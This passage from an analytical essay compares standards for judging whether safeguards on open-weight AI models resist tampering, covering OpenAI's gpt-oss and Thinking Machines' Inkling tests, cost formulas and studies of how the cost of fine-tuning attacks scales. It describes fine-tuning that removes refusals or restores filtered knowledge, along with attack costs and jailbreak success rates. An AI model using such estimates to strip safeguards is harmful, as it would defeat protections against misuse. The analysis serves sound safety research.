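A safeguard could meet the from-scratch standard without protecting anything if the task is easy to learn from scratch. When Henderson and colleagues first set up their experiment, a model with random weights could learn to identify gender from just 10 biographies with over 90% accuracy, so they had to replace the pronouns to make the task harder. On the original task, a safeguard could have made the released model no better than a random one, as the standard requires, and an attacker would still have needed only 10 examples.

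Tse and colleagues don't use the comparison with retraining to decide on releases either. Their framework allows full release of a model's weights under standard measures only if the risk is broadly acceptable even with the model's safeguards removed. This avoids estimating how long a safeguard will last, but it also means a better safeguard can't by itself qualify a dangerous model for unrestricted release.

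An attacker may be able to download a comparable model that someone else has already trained, so training a new model is often not the cheapest alternative to tampering. When it isn't, the price of training doesn't cap how expensive tampering needs to be.

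## The alternative-model standard: should tampering cost as much as using another open model?

Under the alternative-model standard, a safeguard works if tampering with it takes at least as many resources as getting the same capability from another open model. If another open model is as good at the harmful task and easier to misuse, an attacker will download that one, so making tampering even harder adds no protection.

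The underlying argument, which Tse and colleagues give in their framework for open-weight releases, is that a model adds very little risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Risk measured against what people can already do is usually called marginal risk. Developers reason this way about closed models too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models when judging the risk of their own.

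### What a safeguard adds

The argument gives a simple formula for what a safeguard is worth, where "min" means the smaller of two numbers:

added cost = min(cost with the safeguard, cheapest other route) − min(cost without the safeguard, cheapest other route)

The standard compares the costs of reaching the same level of the same harmful capability, including everything the attacker pays for, such as running the model. The cheapest alternative to tampering is often another open model, but it could be a jailbroken closed model.

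For example, suppose that a harmful task costs $10 with a new model if it has no safeguard and $200 if it has one, and that another open model can do the same task for $50. (These numbers are invented.) Without the safeguard, the attacker uses the new model and pays $10. With it, the attacker switches to the other model and pays $50. The safeguard has added $40, although a tampering experiment on the new model alone would suggest $190. The result depends heavily on the price of the alternative:

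| Price by another model | Attacker pays without the safeguard | Attacker pays with it | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | $200 | $190 |
| $50 | $10 | $50 | $40 |
| $5 | $5 | $5 | $0 |

Before the model's release, the attacker in the second row pays $50. Releasing it without a safeguard lowers this to $10, and releasing it with a safeguard that costs $30 to remove lowers it to $30. With the $200 safeguard, the attacker still pays $50. A developer who meets the standard therefore doesn't make the attack cheaper for anyone, which is probably the best argument for the standard.

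The alternative has to be a different model. If altered copies of the released model counted, any safeguard would meet the standard as soon as someone uploaded a copy with the safeguard removed.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI reasoned along these lines when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tampered with the larger model before publishing it, to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. The paper assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

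They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusal rate to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including the WMDP biology and chemistry sets. They had OpenAI's closed model o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols, then trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises, giving it a command line and standard hacking tools.

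The biology comparison covered three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of o3 without refusals. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the tampered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. It was generally stronger than the open models, though it was about level with Kimi K2 on one test, only slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on another and indistinguishable from all three on a third. It was clearly better than them on the fourth, which asks what went wrong in laboratory procedures that aren't available online. In separate tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with web access.

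After the cybersecurity training, scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In the five simulated networks, every model failed without hints. OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3 on these tests, so this half of the study doesn't show whether an open alternative existed.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance what was available, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. It also considered absolute capability by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals. Attackers couldn't get that version, so it was not really an alternative to gpt-oss. But OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Scoring below o3 was therefore evidence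 that gpt-oss was not very dangerous, regardless of what other models people could download.

The comparison with open models has errors in both directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. But OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss on fairly small training sets and did not try restoring the hazardous documents it had filtered out of pretraining, which could have made gpt-oss look less dangerous than it was. Restoring those documents may not have made much difference. OpenAI had also roughly halved several of the biology datasets used in pretraining, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model without that reduction.

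### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

The AI company Thinking Machines made a similar decision in July 2026 about its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the main question was whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models.

Thinking Machines ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuned versions gave no new help with the dangerous subjects and remained comparable to existing open models.

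The assessment reports no scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was. The attack also seems to have been milder than OpenAI's, because it trained the models to comply rather than to get better at biology or hacking. But Thinking Machines was more careful about drawing conclusions from such a comparison, calling the finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use, for instance because it handles images and audio as well as text.

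### Comparing capability instead of cost

Both companies removed the safeguards, then asked whether the resulting model could do more than the models people could already download. Neither based its decision on what it would cost an attacker to remove the safeguards. In terms of the formula, they assumed this cost was zero and checked whether another route already cost as little as using the new model without safeguards.

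If an existing open model is already as dangerous as the new one, no safeguard on the new model can add protection. Suppose an attack costs $10 with the existing model, and $10 with the new model unless a safeguard raises that to $200. The safeguard then raises the attacker's lowest cost by min($200, $10) − min($10, $10) = $0. The release doesn't make the attack cheaper either, with or without the safeguard. Requiring a new model to be no more dangerous than existing ones is stricter than the alternative-model standard, which would also allow the release of a more dangerous model if its safeguard were expensive enough to remove. But this requirement doesn't test the safeguard, so a developer could meet it with refusals that fail after ten fine-tuning steps.

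Assuming that equally capable models cost an attacker the same to use is an approximation, because the alternative may have its own safeguards. The attacker would then have to remove them or find a copy that someone else has already stripped of them. This extra effort is small enough to ignore if the safeguards are refusals, but it would not be if the alternative had lost the relevant knowledge.

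The approach is less convincing when the new model is slightly better, as gpt-oss was at finding laboratory errors. The formula applies to one level of capability at a time, and no other open model reached gpt-oss's level as published. The cheapest alternative would have been to fine-tune one of them to that level, but OpenAI says it lacked the capacity to do this for every model. Its conclusion that gpt-oss was no significant advance therefore depends on a judgment about how large an advance is acceptable.

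### How the baseline rises

Every model that a developer publishes becomes an alternative for the next developer to point to. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many minor marginal risks could add up to a substantial one and lead someone to inadvertently release an unacceptably dangerous technology. The essay *marginal risk is bs* calls this "baby steps towards catastrophe". OpenAI's researchers raise the same concern about open-weight releases in their study.

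The alternative-model standard wouldn't allow this drift if it were strictly applied. If no single release makes an attack cheaper, a hundred of them don't either. The drift comes from tolerating small changes. If every developer accepts a release that makes an attack 10% cheaper, an attack that cost $1,000 will cost $349 after ten releases and less than $100 after 22. Measurement error can have the same effect. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error of several percentage points, so each of a series of real improvements could look like no change.

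The baseline also rises when a developer doesn't apply the standard at all. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.AI released GLM-5.3, which can build working cyberattacks on its own, without meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its refusals 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their finding is consistent with a test of the previous model by the nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

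Open models became much better at hacking within a year. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through. The tests differ, so we can't calculate a rate of progress from them. But a developer who released a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in July 2026 could truthfully have said that it added nothing new, even though no open model had been nearly as good at hacking when OpenAI made its decision.

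One remedy is to also compare models with a fixed point in the past. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline that includes the riskiest models already available with one that allows only the technology of a past year, such as 2023. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) particularly opposes judging open releases against earlier ones, because open releases are irreversible.

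A fixed baseline would show how far the total risk has risen, which a comparison with current models doesn't show. It helps less in deciding whether to release a single model, since holding that model back doesn't remove the equally dangerous ones already online. Developers need the comparison with current models to see what their own release changes, and the fixed baseline to see whether the existing risk is already unacceptable.

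### How long the best open model has no alternative

A model that is better than every other open model at some harmful task has no open alternative, so the standard doesn't limit how much protection is worthwhile. The limit goes back up to the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, unless there is a cheaper way to get the same capability.

Better closed models usually exist, but they are not necessarily easy to misuse. Fasano and colleagues found that the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 did not succeed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Tse and colleagues advise that releases beyond the closed frontier need the most intensive testing, but a model well short of that frontier can still give attackers something they couldn't get before.

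Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones roughly indicate how long this lasts. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open one. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the gap was 93 days. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap in general capability at four months for the first part of 2026.

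The gap looks longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in October 2026, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. AISI's July estimate was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

Judging by these figures, if a company published the weights of its best closed model today, another open model would catch up in roughly three to seven months. A large jump could take longer to match. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would reproduce the leap in hacking ability two closed models made in April. But by late September, Fasano and colleagues were comparing GLM-5.3 with one of those two, Claude Mythos Preview, which had been announced five months earlier.

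If a model leads other open models but not closed ones, its lead over the next open model matters more. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind the closed models and 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If open models keep improving at about the pace that closed ones did, Ergo's successors would need about three months to match K3.1 Pro, though another Chinese model might do so sooner. The recent history of hacking ability fits this estimate. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the most capable open model in AISI's July tests, but Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 by mid-September.

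In the invented example, a leading model's $200 safeguard might therefore add $190 to the cost of the task for about three months, $40 once another model can do it for $50, and nothing once one can do it for $10 or less. Three months could be valuable to people fixing vulnerable software, but the safeguard has to last that long, and refusals usually don't.

Closed models may have reached the same level as a leading open model months before its release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points out that risks behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while those at the frontier may be unfamiliar. Experience with the closed models helps a developer decide what to test for, but it is a weaker guide to how much harm an open release will cause, because the closed models had monitoring and account bans.

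### Equal scores, different models

Two models with the same benchmark scores may not be equally useful to an attacker. OpenAI's study compares models only by these scores and lists ease of fine-tuning, ease of running the model and the rate of made-up answers among the factors it left out.

Open models can differ widely in running costs alone. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long hacking attempt of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who needed a hundred attempts would pay $4,600 or $119. DeepSeek's model got less far in those tests, so the two are not interchangeable. But if a new model matched GLM-5.2 at DeepSeek's price, its release would make those hundred attempts about $4,500 cheaper without advancing capability, and a $200 safeguard would offset very little of that.

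Size matters for similar reasons. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, as much memory as 19 H100 chips have. Someone who wants to work privately on a home computer can't use it, so a much smaller model with the same abilities would let that person do something new. Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

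Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. If an older open model scores well partly because it is familiar with the public questions, a developer who relies on that score will overestimate the model and conclude too easily that a new release adds nothing.

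The formula can cover most of this, because price, hardware and wasted attempts are all costs. A developer would only need to measure the cost of completing a harmful task with each model, rather than compare scores as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did. This is easier with open models than with closed ones, since the developer can download the alternatives and tamper with them too.

Comparing one attacker's costs misses other differences between models. Williams and colleagues point out that some risks grow with the number of users, so a popular model can do more harm than an obscure one with the same abilities. They also cite research showing that people can combine two models with different strengths to do harm they couldn't do with either model alone, so a new model might add risk even if it is no better than existing ones at any single task.

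### Waiting for other developers

The standard gives developers little reason to invest in safeguards as long as another developer doesn't. Suppose that three developers are about to publish equally capable models, that misusing any of them costs $10 without a safeguard, and that a safeguard would raise this to $200. If only one or two developers add it, the attacker can use an unprotected model and still pay $10. The cost rises to $200 only when all three have added it.

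Under the formula, the first two safeguards are worth nothing and the third is worth $190, but only because the first two are in place. A developer who calculates the value of a safeguard on its own will get zero unless the other developers have already added theirs, so all three could reasonably decide to do nothing.

Companies' expectations of one another can make this worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies take into account the models they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Williams and colleagues add that one company with weak safeguards could lead several others to lower theirs at the same time. OpenAI's framework partly protects against this. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards in response to a competitor, it promises to say so publicly and to remain more protective than that competitor.

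Safeguards can be useful before every developer cooperates. The first developer to publish a model with a new capability has no competitor to wait for, and its safeguard has its full value until an equally capable unprotected model appears. It is too late to restrict capabilities that people can already download in an unprotected form, even if every developer cooperates. A company that hopes to be first with a new capability has to develop and test safeguards beforehand, on models where the formula gives them no value.

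Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), although anyone could already download GLM-5.3. Under the formula, this reduction has no value against attacks that GLM-5.3 can carry out at a similar cost. Its value against attacks that only an unrestricted Kimi K3.1 Pro could have carried out depends on how much it costs to restore what Moonshot removed.

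## The named-attacker standard, and how the three standards judge the same release

The from-scratch and alternative-model standards compare tampering with other ways of getting the same capability. A safeguard can meet either standard and still be cheap enough for almost anyone to remove. The named-attacker standard instead specifies a particular attacker, their budget, and a time period. A safeguard meets it if tampering costs more than that budget throughout the period.

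A safe's rating works in much the same way, but a burglar's drill will cost about as much in three years as it does today, while computing will cost less. Removing a safeguard therefore has to cost well over the attacker's budget at release if it is to stay over that budget until the end of the period.

### Choosing an attacker

Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four groups. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single server. Professional teams can retrain all of a model's weights and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have skills, data and money comparable to those of the model's developer. The framework doesn't specify a dollar budget for any group.

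Computer security has more precise definitions of attackers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sorts those who might steal a company's secret weights by operational capacity. The top class is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on one operation, with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. This kind of definition covers people, time and access as well as money.

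OpenAI's test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* doesn't assess whether a safeguard could put tampering out of that attacker's reach. It also doesn't specify how long the safeguard would have to do so.

### $10,000 for three years

The forum essay that priced the *Deep Ignorance* attack at $200 considers a much poorer attacker, with $10,000 to spend on computing. It supposes that a safeguard should hold for three years, to give other people time to put different defences in place. The calculation is:

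required cost today = budget × (yearly fall in cost)^years

If only hardware improves, the cost of removing the safeguard falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, or 2.74 over three years, so removal must cost about $27,000 today. If better methods also help the attacker and the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, the three-year factor is 74 and removal must cost about $740,000 today. A safeguard that only just passes at the slower rate would last eight months at the faster one.

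The faster rate is doubtful here, because it comes from estimates of what it takes to train a new model to a given level. Someone tampering with a released model can't use a better architecture or better pretraining data, because both are already fixed. A better optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, may also be of limited use. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained their main models with a newer optimiser called Muon and found that attacks with the older AdamW were slower. They cite other research in which fine-tuning also worked less well when its optimiser differed from the one used in pretraining. An optimiser invented next year might therefore speed up the training of new models more than attacks on old ones.

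Other improvements do carry over, such as faster training software and better ways of choosing data. If these made attacks on a fixed model 1.5 times cheaper each year, on top of the hardware gains, breaking the safeguard would have to cost about $93,000 today. New attacks are harder to allow for because they don't appear at a steady rate. Outside tests overturned TAR's original claim within four months, without relying on cheaper chips.

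Better training methods also make it cheaper for the attacker to train a replacement. For an expensive model, this makes no difference within three years. If Evo 2 cost $10 million to train, a comparable model would still cost $135,000 after three years at the faster rate. The *Deep Ignorance* models cost only $47,000 each. At the same rate, a replacement would cost less than $10,000 after 13 months, so no safeguard could keep the capability out of this attacker's reach for three years. For large models, $27,000 is probably closer to the right requirement than $740,000, as long as nobody finds a much better attack.

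### Whether larger models are harder to tamper with

The *Deep Ignorance* models have about 7 billion weights, and many current models are far larger. To estimate what tampering would cost for those, the essay assumes a power law:

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^k

C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ weights, and C is the cost for a model with N weights. If k is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to attack, as happens when the attacker needs the same number of tokens. If k is above 1, attacking a larger model also takes more tokens, and if k is below 1, it takes fewer.

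For a model with 700 billion weights, N ÷ N₀ is 100. Raising the cost from $200 to $27,000 takes a factor of 137, and 100^k reaches 137 when k is about 1.1. The table gives the k required for other cases:

| Cost at 7 billion weights | 70 billion, costs fall 1.4× a year | 70 billion, 4.2× | 700 billion, 1.4× | 700 billion, 4.2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
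| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In the $200 row, the attacker must use 1.4 times as many tokens on the larger model as on the smaller one in the easiest case, and 370 times as many in the hardest.

The $50 row is included because the $200 starting figure is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues reported 17 hours on two chips, which Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret as the total for all four fine-tuning runs. They put a single run at about 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. Rosati and colleagues also found that the way an attack is set up can change how long it takes, which is another reason to treat $200 as a rough figure. The true cost could also be higher, because the attack didn't fully restore the filtered models.

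### What experiments have found

Two studies from late 2026 make it possible to calculate k for some safeguards.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn to predict the amino acids in a protein, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. For each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data with viral proteins filtered out. They then fine-tuned filtered models on viral proteins and measured how much computation it took to match the unfiltered model of the same size at predicting hidden amino acids.

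This took 0.29 to 0.44 × 10¹⁸ operations at 150 million weights, 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ at 650 million, and 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion. The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. Between the smallest and largest models, k is about 1.3 using the midpoints, but it could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.5 within the ranges.

The increase was uneven, however, with k about 1.7 between 150 and 650 million weights but only about 1 between 650 million and 3 billion. The 650-million model needed 0.9 to 1.05 billion tokens and the 3-billion model 0.8 to 1.3 billion, so the largest model may not have needed any more data than the one before it. With one training run per model, it is hard to know whether the growth is really slowing.

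At $4 per chip-hour, recovery cost at most $79, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues write that the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If cost grows as the number of weights raised to the power k, a k of 1.3 would put it at about $2,300 for a model with 40 billion weights, the size of Evo 2. For the cost to reach $27,000 at that size, k would have to be 2.3.

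Glarou and Jaggi compared several safeguards on language models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their own method, DETER, filters medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, it also takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

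Multiplying those tokens by the size of the model gives the relative cost of each attack, and from that k:

| Safeguard | Tokens needed at 113 million weights | Tokens needed at 1.03 billion | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 | 0.9 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 | 1.2 |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 | 0.9 |
| DETER | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 1.8 |

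These exponents are rough because Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and, for the largest size, made the token filter stricter and DETER weaker. But the contrast between DETER and the other methods is large, and was clear at 521 million weights, before they changed the settings.

DETER's k of 1.8 is as high as the essay requires for a model with 700 billion weights if costs fall rapidly, but the attack starts from a very low cost. Training a model with 1.03 billion weights on 2.09 million tokens takes about 38 seconds on one H100, or four cents at $4 an hour. If k stayed at 1.8 up to 700 billion weights, the attack would cost about $5,000, which the $10,000 attacker can afford. Restoring useful knowledge probably costs more, since the DETER models were still worse than the filtered ones on medical questions long after they had caught up at predicting medical text. The $5,000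 estimate is also unreliable, and could be too high or too low, because it extends the trend to a model nearly 700 times larger.

The protein results are compatible with an earlier study that seems to contradict them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning as a proportion of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more, and describe the two findings as contrary. But Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, so their pretraining compute grew roughly with the square of model size, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount of data for every size. The falling share in the first study therefore means only that k is below 2, and the rising share in the second means that k is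 above 1, so a k of 1.3 fits both. Similarly, the tokens needed to undo DETER fell from 0.017% of pretraining to 0.010% while the cost of the attack rose almost fiftyfold.

### Why k depends on the attack

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) studies how the resources a defender needs grow with model size. In one set of public data, the compute needed to make small classifiers resist most attacks grew as N^0.6. Canale warns that an exponent is specific to a particular risk, method and test. That warning also applies to attacks, although this exponent does not measure the resources needed for tampering.

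Ehghaghi and colleagues found that going from 0.5 to 7 billion weights multiplied the resources needed for one prompt-only attack by 20 (k = 1.1), but for another by only 2.8 (k = 0.4). Kuo and colleagues found that an attack that removes refusals without fine-tuning didn't require trying more settings on larger models.

Canale also proves that when a defender's total cost is the sum of several costs growing at different rates, tests on small models underestimate how fast the total will grow. For an attacker who can choose between methods, such tests can overestimate how fast costs will grow. Suppose one attack costs $10 on a model with 1 billion weights and has a k of 1.5, while another costs $100 and has a k of 1. Both cost $10,000 at 100 billion weights. Below that size the first is cheaper, so tests on small models would measure a k of 1.5. Above it, the attacker would switch to the second,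 and k would fall to 1. A trend that favours the defender in fine-tuning attacks on small models is therefore weak evidence that a large model will be expensive to tamper with.

### Compute and the other costs of an attack

The main objection to a $10,000 threshold is that compute may be a small part of a biological attacker's costs. Suppose that laboratory work, materials and staff cost $200,000 (an invented figure). A safeguard that adds $27,000 would then stop only groups with between $200,000 and $227,000 to spend, because poorer groups couldn't carry out the attack anyway and richer ones could pay for the tampering. The trial in which access to AI models gave novices no clear benefit in the laboratory suggests that lack of practical skill is also a serious obstacle.

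This objection is strong, but it depends on a group removing the safeguard whenever it can afford to. A group will want to remove it only if the model saves more than the tampering costs. If the model would save a group $15,000 in experts' time, a safeguard that costs $27,000 to remove makes the model not worth using. The group may still attack, but without the model's help. The objection also matters less for attacks carried out entirely on a computer, where there is no laboratory to pay for and tampering could be the largest expense.

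A common reply, very likely correct, is that safeguards still filter out casual misuse by people who are curious or angry but haven't set aside any money. Tse and colleagues think that even easily disabled filters deter unsophisticated users. If so, a safeguard doesn't need to cost $27,000 to break in order to stop these people. The filtering also stops working once someone uploads an altered copy.

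The essay's calculation covers only compute, and some of the other costs of tampering may fall more slowly. Suppose the training data for an attack on a filtered model costs $20,000, the low end of the estimate by O'Brien and colleagues. Unless the price of the data fell by half, the attack would cost more than $10,000 for three years even if compute became free. Maiwald and colleagues point out that most of the data relevant to protein models is already public, so a developer of such a model can't rely on the cost of data to keep attacks expensive.

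### Three releases, three sets of verdicts

The next table gives invented costs for three models that might be released today. The named attacker has $10,000 to spend at any point in the next three years, and costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, so tampering must cost at least $27,000 now to stay beyond that budget. Where no other open model has the capability, the alternative-model standard uses the cost of the cheapest remaining route, which in these examples is training a comparable model.

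| | Mid-ranking general model | Most capable open model | Specialised biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of tampering | $500 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost with another open model | $50 | None available | None available |
| Cost of training a comparable model | $20 million | $300 million | $20,000 |
| From-scratch standard | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Alternative-model standard | Passes | Fails | Passes |
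| Named-attacker standard | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The mid-ranking model passes the alternative-model standard only because an attacker can get the same help elsewhere for $50. A better safeguard that cost $60,000 to remove would also pass the named-attacker standard, but the attacker would still pay $50 for the help elsewhere. A developer who uses the named-attacker standard therefore also has to check what else the attacker could use.

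Tampering with the most capable model costs $60,000, which is 1/5,000 of the cost of training it from scratch, so the release fails the from-scratch standard. It passes the named-attacker standard because the chosen attacker has only $10,000. It would fail on the first day against the attacker in OpenAI's study, who has at least $1 million. It would also fail after 15 months if the cost of tampering fell by a factor of 4.2 a year, because tampering would then cost less than $10,000.

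But three years may be the wrong period for this model, since an equally capable open model without a safeguard could appear within about seven months. To hold off the $10,000 attacker for seven months, a safeguard must cost $12,000 to break today at the slower rate and $23,000 at the faster one. This safeguard passes at both rates. Once the other model appears, the release will also pass the alternative-model standard, even though its safeguard has not changed.

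The biology model has a perfect safeguard by the from-scratch standard, far better than any researchers have achieved. Under the assumptions of Maiwald and colleagues, pretraining their largest protein model would cost about $19,000, and it cost at most 0.4% of that to undo the filtering. If tampering cost $80 instead of $20,000, the biology model in the table would fail all three standards.

The release fails the named-attacker standard even with a perfect safeguard, because the model is so cheap to train. In about two years, hardware gains alone would bring the cost of a replacement below $10,000. A developer who takes this attacker seriously therefore needs protections other than a safeguard on the weights. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to train them. Their models needed data from a virus family to predict its proteins well, so restricting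 data could hold back even an attacker with plenty of compute, but only if that data isn't already public.

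## Why the criteria are often left unstated

The same release can meet one of the three standards and fail another, so a claim that a safeguard works means little unless readers know which standard it meets. Researchers publishing defences and companies publishing models rarely specify this.

### What papers and release documents state

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten most downloaded families of language models released in 2025, and for six image and video models that people commonly use to make deepfakes. None of the sixteen reports mentions training for tamper resistance. Six of the ten language-model reports mention removing unsafe training data, two of them in three sentences or fewer.

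Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with a reported pre-release tampering test. That count is now out of date, because in July 2026 Thinking Machines reported fine-tuning Inkling to comply with harmful requests.

A developer that reports no test may still have run one. Casper and colleagues give three possible reasons for the gaps: developers don't use these techniques, they use them without documenting it, or the techniques don't yet work well enough. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at three large developers. Meta said it had evaluated its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but published neither the methods nor the results. Alibaba briefly reported how often Qwen-2.5 complied with harmful requests, apparently with its safeguards intact. DeepSeek had published no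 safety evaluations by then.

Even a staged release can lack a stated criterion. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, cite the company's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access. Selected security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI published the weights only once "safety evaluations and release preparations were complete". Tse and colleagues don't say what result would have stopped the release.

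Research papers give more detail about attacks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, for instance, reported the steps, tokens, chips and hours of theirs. The table compares five research papers with the two companies' tests:

| Work | Attacker's budget in the tests | What counts as success for the attacker | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024 | "Reasonable", for example 500 steps | A lower safety score, with no pass mark | 12 other safeguards |
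| Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025 | Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, or removing refusals without training | No threshold | The same model before tampering |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | 305 million tokens | Matching the unfiltered model | Unfiltered and circuit-broken models |
| *TamperBench*, 2026 | 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack | More compliance, with at most 10% of ability lost | 21 models |
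| Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026 | 500 steps | Recovery without "extensive" fine-tuning | 11 models |
| OpenAI on gpt-oss, 2025 | Millions of dollars for computing | A significant advance on available models | o3 and three open models |
| Thinking Machines on Inkling, 2026 | Not published | New help with dangerous subjects | Existing open models |

Every row has a comparison and most have a budget, but none specifies the minimum resources that tampering must require for the safeguard to count as successful. These works are not a random sample, and some others do set a minimum. Deng and colleagues, for example, required that fine-tuning their protected image models take at least as many resources as training from scratch.

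The entry for Dahlgren and Muhamed comes from their definition of a tamper-resistant model, in which recovering removed knowledge takes "extensive" fine-tuning and the model loses little general ability in the process. They don't specify how much fine-tuning is extensive. Their own attacks ran for 500 steps of eight passages each, or at most about 8 million tokens. On a model with 8 billion weights, that would take roughly one chip-hour at the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* attack and cost about $3.

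They rank the models by a single score. Every 100 steps of the attack, they multiply the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong by its accuracy on general tests. The score is the average of all these products. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no added tampering defence, came first with 0.358. The TAR model came last with 0.145 because it had lost most of its general ability.

This score has no passing threshold. Suppose a model with no safeguard correctly answers half of the WMDP questions and 70% of the general ones throughout the attack. Its score would be 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, enough for second place. The ranking can show that one model did better than another, but not that any of them is safe to release.

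### Reasons with some evidence behind them

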